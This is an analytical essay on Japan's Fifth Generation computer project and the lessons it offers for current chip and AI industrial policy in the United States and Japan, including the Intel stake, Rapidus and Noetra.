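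Useful programs ran well below the machines' peak speed. Basic operations took 10 to 100 times longer when they involved two processors instead of one. A program for routing the wires on a chip ran 16 times faster on 64 special processors than on one, about as fast as on a high-end general-purpose computer. Furukawa expected ICOT's largest machine to run it 20 times faster still.

Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, reproduces the committee's targets. The table compares them with what ICOT had at the end.

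| Target set before the start | What ICOT had built by the end |
|---|---|
| A prototype with 1,000 processors | 256 processors in each of the largest machines on show in June 1992; 512 in the largest it eventually built |
| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | About 150 million |
| A logic language linking hardware and software | KL1, and an operating system of about 133,000 lines |
| Computers for processing knowledge | Demonstrations, including chip design, protein analysis and legal reasoning |

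The speed figure comes from the American AI researchers Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993), who add that no customer was using the applications. ICOT therefore landed near the bottom of its target range for speed and reached about half its target for processors. It did not come close to building the talking, reasoning computer that the public had heard about. The German computer scientist Bibel (1992) writes in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that the planners had included a grand vision for political reasons, and that the public mistook it for a list of targets.

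### Why the machines did not reach the market

In 1982 it was reasonable to think that AI needed special hardware. American companies such as Symbolics thought so too, and they sold it profitably for a few years. Then Apollo and Sun brought out general-purpose workstations with standard parts and a standard operating system, Unix. MIT Technology Review's *Questioning Japan's Miracle* (1997), a review of Scott Callon's *Divided Sun*, reports that these workstations quickly took over the market.

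Special hardware has to beat the ordinary computers on sale when it is finished. Suppose a special processor takes four years to develop and will be five times as fast as today's ordinary ones. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they will be more than six times as fast by then, and the special one will be behind. Bibel, who admired the project, accepted that this might be happening but believed that dedicated machines would win in the end.

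The hardware also held back the software. Large KL1 programs ran properly only on ICOT's own machines, so hardly anyone outside could try them. MITI gave the software away in 1992 and paid for a two-year follow-on project to make it work on Unix computers. By then many AI researchers had become more interested in an approach outside ICOT's plan, neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that people write down.

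The firms had never been keen on the project. Ray cites Michael Cusumano, a historian of the software industry, who found that only the company with the hardware contract showed any enthusiasm. NEC sold an airline crew-scheduling system that came out of the early work, but the system relied on conventional technology. At the 1992 exhibition, NEC left its logo off its equipment so that the public would not connect the company with the project. Feigenbaum and Shrobe attribute the manufacturers' disenchantment to the lack of applications that customers wanted and to the use of a programming language outside the mainstream.

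By the mid-1980s the firms wanted to switch to workstations. MITI refused because, according to Callon, taxpayers and the Ministry of Finance "want to see something in metal in return for their yen", and a new kind of computer would satisfy them better than software running on somebody else's computer. MITI had also promised the Ministry of Finance a machine with 1,000 processors, and it extended the project by a year partly to keep trying to build it. Futuristic research also avoided annoying the United States, which was already complaining about Japanese exports.

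Other research centres of the time changed course more easily. Bull, ICL and Siemens set up a laboratory in Munich in 1984, without government money and about half the size of ICOT. Ray reports that it shifted its emphasis as circumstances changed. MITI also seems to have learned from this, since its next ten-year programme, Real World Computing, was to try several approaches and choose between them partway through.

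Callon sees the episode as part of a general breakdown in Japanese high-tech policy. While Japanese firms were behind IBM, they tolerated each other because they had a common opponent. Once they had caught up, they competed mainly with one another and no longer shared the ministry's goals. In another MITI consortium, which worked on supercomputers, Fujitsu banned visiting engineers from NEC and Hitachi from the bus between the station and its laboratory, in case they overheard something. Of the four consortia Callon studied, only the VLSI project came close to success, which he attributes to large subsidies at a time when the firms were short of money and afraid of IBM.

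The Fifth Generation project fits this account only in part. Researchers from eight rival firms worked together in one laboratory, probably because, as Ray suggests, the work was too far from the market to involve trade secrets. The main conflict was between the firms and the ministry. But that conflict is connected to the problem of rivalry among firms, because research remote enough for rivals to share is often research none of them urgently needs. The VLSI laboratory avoided this because all five members already knew they needed finer circuits. MIT Technology Review also objects that Callon treats the failure of high-tech consortia as the failure of Japanese industrial policy, when MITI had done useful work in older and less advanced industries.

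### Judging it as public research

Garvey (2018), a historian of technology, thinks in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that most people have judged the project by the wrong standard. MITI had no plans for a commercial product. In a later article, Garvey describes the project as the first large national AI project that was free of military influence and the profit motive, open to foreigners, and intended as a public good. On this view, Americans mistook the project for a Japanese bid for economic dominance, then called it a failure because it didn't achieve that dominance.

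Garvey is right that nobody planned a product, and ten years is a short time for basic research to pay off. But the commercial standard for judging the project came partly from Japan. *Creative Computing*, an American magazine, quoted Japanese planners in 1984 as saying that the project would "provide our country with bargaining power". MITI had asked the firms for half the money, presumably because it expected them to benefit. Some of the harshest criticism also came from Japan, where *Nikkei Business* reported in 1992 on tension between the firms and the government. Fuchi spoke of criticism from inside and outside the country in a *New York Times* story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

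The foreign scientists who assessed the project in 1992 were much kinder. Bibel called it an outstanding success, though he put its economic impact at "probably close to zero". He was impressed that ICOT had used a single logic language for the operating system, the databases and the applications, and had written so much parallel software so quickly. He also thought the project had made Japanese computer scientists full members of the international research community. Shapiro agreed that ICOT had reached its technical goals, but found that it had shown only that logic programming was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on the artificial setting, and thought people who needed the applications should have developed them.

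These assessments came from supporters of the project. According to the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop*, the organisers had invited foreign scientists who had cooperated with the project and encouraged it, and Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased. His and Shapiro's technical findings are still useful, especially the unfavourable ones.

Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, considered the planning the most valuable part of the project because it brought together experts from Japan and abroad and passed their knowledge to Japanese industry. He also defended the choice of logic, since neural networks were "a good seven years away" in 1982. That is a fair defence of the original decision, but it does not explain why ICOT should have kept to logic alone in 1989, seven years later.

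The project's most widely supported benefit is that it trained researchers. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, found that a temporary institute with borrowed staff was an effective way to bring together Japanese researchers, who seldom changed employers. They considered the spread of the resulting knowledge the project's most important contribution, but doubted that the project was a model for later ones. Nobody has estimated the value of this training or shown that MITI needed to build five parallel computers to provide it.

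### How other governments responded

The 1981 announcement had a more immediate effect abroad than the research ever did. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems at Stanford, gave an invited speech at the launch conference in Tokyo and called for more international collaboration. By Garvey's account, Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn them about Japan. American AI research had lost much of its military funding in the 1970s, and Feigenbaum wanted to revive it.

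In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge was replacing material resources as the source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to dominate the knowledge industry. Success would make Japan the leading industrial power, and the United States might end up as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They wanted the United States to respond with a large national project of its own. Their argument depended on the Japanese machines working roughly as advertised. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and critic of AI, pointed out in a review that leading American researchers had made nearly identical claims 25 years earlier.

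The United States launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) spent an extra $1 billion on it over ten years. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, trace it to Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and wanted funds for his research community. Kahn's scheme was for better chips to support better computer designs, which would in turn support AI. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, tied this scheme to President Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. The official plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), opens with problems in defence and recent advances in technology. Worries about Japan helped Cooper sell the programme, but Kahn's ideas and the military money could well have produced something similar without them.

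American companies reacted more directly. In 1982 a group of them founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a joint research company in Texas, and Congress later relaxed antitrust law to make such cooperation easier. Ray calls the corporation the main response outside government to the Fifth Generation.

Japan's influence is clearest in Britain. British officials had hoped to share in the Japanese project, but found that Japan mostly wanted access to British expertise in AI. The AI researcher Donald Michie reportedly compared this to "cooperating with a vacuum cleaner". In July 1982 a minister told Parliament that British support for the field was "rather fragmentary" and that he had appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom (Hansard, 1982). *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) confirms that the government set up the committee in response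 to Japan. The programme that followed cost £350 million over five years, with £200 million from the government, and covered chips, software engineering, expert systems and human-computer interaction.

The Alvey programme was an odd step for Margaret Thatcher's government, which opposed picking winners. Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, writes that the programme's origins "lie in Swindon and Tokyo". Swindon was the home of Britain's science research council, so some of the impetus was domestic. Quarrels between departments had held up earlier efforts, according to The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration*, and the Alvey report ended the deadlock. Without the news from Tokyo, Britain's programme would probably have been smaller or later. Keliher also found that large defence and telecommunications companies steered the programme towards their own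 short-term interests. The official evaluation, on which Ray worked, concluded that the programme had strengthened British research but that the industry's market share had fallen while it ran.

The evidence that the Fifth Generation prompted a foreign programme is weakest for ESPRIT, the European Community's joint research programme in information technology, which began in 1984. Bibel calls it a direct consequence of the Fifth Generation, while Garvey says the size of the American budget inspired it. ESPRIT covered microelectronics, software engineering, factory automation and systems for offices and homes, which suggests a broader purpose than either explanation implies. Treleaven, who advised the European Commission, thought Japan had mainly changed how Europe organised its research. He recalled that before 1981 companies and universities had little to do with each other, even within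 one country.

Ray believes Western governments misunderstood the Japanese consortia they were copying. Those consortia helped firms catch up with existing products, and each firm kept its commercial secrets. Alvey and ESPRIT funded research that was far from commercial use and expected the partners to share what they learned, so they had more in common with the Fifth Generation project than with the VLSI project.

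## How the case is used for and against AI and chip policy today

In the 1980s Western governments copied Japanese policy because they feared Japanese competition. They now fear Chinese competition, and both supporters and opponents of chip and AI subsidies cite Japan's experience as evidence.

### The case for state support

The best-known calls to copy MITI itself are decades old. Adam Thierer, an American critic of industrial policy, collects several in the Mercatus Center's *‘Japan Inc.’ and Other Tales of Industrial Policy Apocalypse*. Ezra Vogel wanted the United States to create an elite corps of long-term industrial planners in *Japan as Number One* (1979). Clyde Prestowitz, a former Reagan administration trade official, warned in 1988 that without an industrial policy the country might become an economic "colony-in-the-making". Thierer says Prestowitz has since made much the same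 argument about China.

More recent advocates can use South Korea and China as examples instead of Japan. *Securing the U.S. Industrial Base in Semiconductors*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, does this and defends government support for Intel without mentioning Japan. American firms such as Nvidia and Qualcomm lead the world in chip design, but factories abroad make most of their chips. Intel is the only U.S.-based company that can make leading-edge chips. Without it, the country would depend on Samsung and on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories could be shut down by an earthquake or a war in the Taiwan Strait.

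CSIS adds that Intel can't easily save itself, because it needs orders to survive and customers hesitate to place them with a company that might fail. Its rivals have also had government help. The Korean memory maker SK Hynix survived major downturns only because the state supported a restructuring of its debts, and China spends tens of billions of dollars a year on its chip firms. CSIS wants limits on the aid to Intel. It also discloses that Intel has funded the programme that produced the commentary, though not the commentary itself.

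Japan fits this argument less well than Korea does. Parent companies, not MITI, mainly funded Japan's memory makers through bad years, until the parents ran short of money themselves. A supporter could fairly take that as a reason for the state to step in. But SK Hynix survived, and judging rescues requires looking at the firms that failed as well. CSIS's claim that Sematech restored US competitiveness in memory chips is also weak, since American firms recovered mainly in logic chips.

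The hardest problem for the argument is that aid can't guarantee Intel customers. It can keep Intel's factories open while the company improves. But as CSIS concedes, customers choose TSMC for its technology and service, and the United States can't force them to take second best. If Intel's chips don't become good enough, the government will have to keep paying or lose its supplier despite the aid.

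### The case against

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How America Outcompeted Japan* (2025) that the United States won because of open competition and its readiness to rearrange global supply chains as technology changed. He acknowledges that MITI made IBM and Texas Instruments license patents, and that Japanese firms quickly improved on the licensed technology. By 1980 Japanese car workers were about 17 per cent more productive than American ones. But MITI's system was designed to absorb technology that others had invented. When the gains from information technology finally showed up in productivity statistics in 1995, the United States was well ahead.

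Frey thinks President Trump has forgotten this. Trump urged Intel's chief executive to resign, demanded 15 per cent of the proceeds from certain Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China, and took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel. Frey sees these as arbitrary deals that replace general rules.

A good reply is that the American government also intervened in the 1980s. It funded half of Sematech, negotiated the chip agreement with Japan and paid for the Strategic Computing Initiative. Frey's argument is also weaker on how a country keeps its factories than on how it invents new products. The flexible supply chains that Frey admires are why American chip designers now depend on factories in Taiwan, a risk that won't show up in productivity statistics until something goes wrong.

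Thierer's argument draws on American alarm about Japan in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 1987 members of Congress smashed Japanese electronics with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and in 1991 *The Coming War with Japan* found serious readers. Many of the Japanese ventures that frightened Americans later failed. Japan had working high-definition television by 1979, and Prestowitz cited it as a sign that the United States was falling further behind. But the Japanese standard was analogue, while American developers favoured a digital one, and in 1994 Japan conceded that digital would win. MITI's planners had made a similar mistake in backing electron beams and logic-programming machines.

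In 2000, a research institute in Japan's Ministry of Finance called the Japanese model "the cause of our failure". Thierer's Mercatus Center essay presents this as the government's own admission, but the ministry had opposed MITI over money and powers for decades, so the remark hardly counts as one.

Even if the alarm about Japan was mistaken, the current one about China could still be right, and Thierer accepts that China is a far more serious threat to American interests than Japan ever was. The alarm about Japan was also partly right, since most American firms left the DRAM business. Thierer attributes Japan's slump after 1990 largely to property prices and monetary mistakes, so the slump is weak evidence of whether MITI's policies had worked.

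### The American stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel. Intel said the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Little of this was new money. $5.7 billion came from unpaid grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, and $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme for military chips.

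The government got no board seat and no right to inside information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also gave up its right to claw back, or share in the profits from, $2.2 billion in earlier grants. In return it received a warrant to buy another 5 per cent of the company at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which runs the factories, falls below 51 per cent. The warrant gives Intel a reason to keep its factories, because if its stake fell below that level when the shares were at $56, the government would gain $36 on each share it bought, at the other shareholders' expense.

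The warrant resembles Johnson's market-conforming methods because it leaves the decision to the company. The rest of the contract is less like MITI's system. MITI could withhold the next allocation of foreign currency from a firm that disappointed it, whereas the Commerce Department released Intel's grants immediately and dropped its main claim on the earlier grants.

The government's method of getting the deal was more like MITI's informal guidance. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises court documents that WIRED obtained, which include Intel's notes of a call with a Commerce Department lawyer. The lawyer warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and told Intel to weigh the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. A shareholder is suing and calls this extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate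 and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

MITI pressured IBM into licensing its patents to several Japanese computer makers. The U.S. government pressured Intel and received shares in the company, but other American chipmakers gained no technology.

Trump has pointed to the profit on the government's Intel shares. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, calculates that they were worth about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion on 6 November, still 2.75 times the purchase price. But other chip stocks, such as Arm and Marvell, also peaked in June and then lost more than half their value, so Intel's share price probably reflects investors' hopes for AI more than anything the government did. A profit also wouldn't show that the country had a secure supply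 of chips. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute objects in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected* (2026) that the stake has grown into a large and risky portfolio.

### Japan tries again

Japanese industrial policy faded between the 1980s and the 2010s. After 2001 METI put much of its effort into measures for the whole economy, such as company law and venture capital. Targeting of particular industries became prominent again around 2020 because the leaders of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party were worried about China and about supplies of strategic goods. MITI had treated defence and diplomacy as secondary to growth. The party's leaders also took control of industrial policy, which they had mostly left to officials and less senior politicians.

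Rapidus is the most ambitious chip venture to come out of this. Eight large companies, including Toyota, Sony, NTT and NEC, backed it in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, in Hokkaido, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) reports that the government had provided ¥2.6 trillion by June 2026. That is about 90 times what METI says the state spent on the VLSI project, without adjusting for inflation. METI plans to invest another ¥400 billion by fiscal 2029, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026).

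Rapidus has made progress but is behind schedule. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) found that in July 2026 the company had its most advanced lithography running and had built a prototype transistor. It was talking to 60 potential customers, none of which had committed to buying in volume. By November its transistors worked, but it reportedly couldn't yet combine them into working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). It had needed to do this by the summer to stay on schedule, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in 鉅亨網's *#Rapidus 新聞*.

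On 3 December Rapidus postponed its chips for AI data centres to fiscal 2028 or later. It still plans to start making simpler chips, for cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028 (Faisal, 2026, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*). The company blames customers' rising demands. That may be true, but the delay also fits a company trying to catch up with rivals that keep advancing. TSMC has been mass-producing 2-nanometre chips for Apple since the summer of 2026, according to the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* (2026, *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货*). Rapidus's AI chips will therefore come out nearly two years behind at best.

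Rapidus is part of a much larger plan. In July 2026 Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae's government approved a strategy for ¥370 trillion (about $2.3 trillion) of investment through fiscal 2040, and loosened its spending limits to help pay for it (Li 2026, *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*). AI and chips account for ¥101.6 trillion, or 27 per cent, of the investment (Yu 2026, *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion*).

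The plan names 17 strategic sectors, which seems too many. MITI's Ōjimi listed seven. Government favour is worth less to each sector when more sectors receive it. A long list also makes it easier for politically influential industries to get onto it, as they did in MITI's day. In the plan's defence, nobody knows which of the 17 will succeed. The ¥370 trillion includes private investment that companies may never make.

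### Noetra and the Fifth Generation

The plan's AI side includes a project that closely resembles the Fifth Generation project. In June 2026 METI chose a group led by SoftBank to build a Japanese foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that others can adapt. The group's company, Noetra, is to develop the model mainly for controlling robots. Noetra can receive up to ¥1 trillion over five years. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company gets ¥387.3 billion in the first year and that the rest depends on progress.

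The full sum averages ¥200 billion a year. The Fifth Generation project received about ¥54 billion over ten years, or ¥5.4 billion a year, so Noetra's average annual budget is roughly 37 times as large before adjusting for inflation. Noetra's first year will cost seven times as much as the entire earlier project.

The Fifth Generation researchers designed their own computers, which ordinary machines overtook. The Japanese government will instead buy about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips for a data centre near Osaka, which it wants to complete by 2028, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台* (2026). Noetra can replace the chips as they age, and companies elsewhere should be able to run its model on similar hardware. Forty-four companies, including NEC, have also put in their own money, whereas the firms in the Fifth Generation project contributed only staff.

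Tying funding to progress could fix one of the Fifth Generation project's worst faults, which was that MITI kept pursuing its promised 1,000-processor machine long after the firms had lost interest. But METI could repeat that mistake if it measures Noetra's progress by the size of the model. The number of factories paying to use the model would be a much better measure, although it would set a harder target.

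### Where the comparison holds

The table gives a judgement on whether each feature of the Japanese record favours today's support.

| Point | United States: Intel | Japan: Rapidus and Noetra |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up or frontier | Weakly for | Weakly for Rapidus, mixed for Noetra |
| The state's hold over firms | Against | For |
| Competition at home | Against | Against |
| Discipline from exports | For | For Rapidus, against for Noetra |
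| Officials' expertise | Against | Weakly against |
| Security aims | For | For |

Intel and Rapidus are both trying to catch up with TSMC, and they know that 2-nanometre chips can be made and sold, so they don't have to make the kind of guess that caused Japan's television standard to fail. But in 1960 MITI could make IBM license the technology Japanese firms lacked, and neither the US nor the Japanese government has that power over TSMC. Noetra is catching up in general AI models, but a model that can run robots in many kinds of factory is much closer to the frontier.

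Japan's government has more leverage over the firms it funds than the American government does. Rapidus gets its money in instalments and can't do without the next one. But Rapidus also has leverage over the government, which will find it hard to stop after putting in ¥2.6 trillion. The American government has kept considerable informal power over Intel, but it gave up the formal conditions that could have tied its money to results.

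The lack of domestic competition counts against both American and Japanese policy. Japan's computer and car industries did well with several rival firms, while its single aircraft company lost a lot of money. Intel, Rapidus and Noetra all look more like the aircraft company. A defender could say that leading-edge factories now cost too much for one country to support two competing builders. That is probably right for Japan, but the argument is weaker for developing an AI model.

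Foreign competition can partly make up for this. Intel and Rapidus have to win orders from design firms that could go to TSMC, and Rapidus's lack of firm orders in July was a useful warning. Governments should avoid distorting this test of demand. CSIS wants Washington to encourage design firms to sign long-term contracts with Intel, which would bring in money but make it harder to tell whether customers want the chips. Noetra intends to offer its model widely to Japanese companies, so it may not have to win over foreign buyers for years.

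Johnson thought the system needed expert officials whom politicians left alone. The Intel deal did not work that way. The president announced it two weeks after calling for the chief executive's resignation, and the Commerce Department's lawyer gave the board a deadline of that Friday. Japan has moved away from Johnson's model too. Since 2014 the prime minister and the chief cabinet secretary have vetted appointments to the top 600 civil service posts. These departures from his model matter less if MITI's officials were never as independent as Johnson believed, as the flow of aid to declining industries suggests.

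Security is both governments' best argument, but MITI's record is least useful for judging it. A country may reasonably pay more for chips than they are worth commercially, as it does for an army. South Korea's industrial drive of the 1970s, which also had military motives, did build industries. But supporters of a policy can use security to excuse almost any result. If Rapidus never makes a profit, its supporters can still say that Japan needs it in case Taiwan's factories stop.

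### Reading a rival's plan as a race

In the 1980s, Americans were alarmed by Japan's memory chips and by its Fifth Generation computer project. The alarm over memory chips was about products that customers were already buying, and it was largely justified. The Fifth Generation was still a plan, and Feigenbaum and others mistakenly treated a committee's ambitions as a forecast of what Japan would achieve.

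Some of the people raising the alarm, such as Feigenbaum and DARPA's director, also wanted money for American research. Experts often have a stake in the outcome, and that doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to ask what a rival has built before matching its budget.

Waiting for finished products also has a downside if an early lead lasts. Japan's lead in DRAM didn't last, but a lead in AI might, and the 1980s don't provide enough evidence to tell. The distinction between plans and products still applies, including to Japan's latest announcements. The government wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026), and any foreign government that treats this target as a forecast would repeat the mistake made in 1982.
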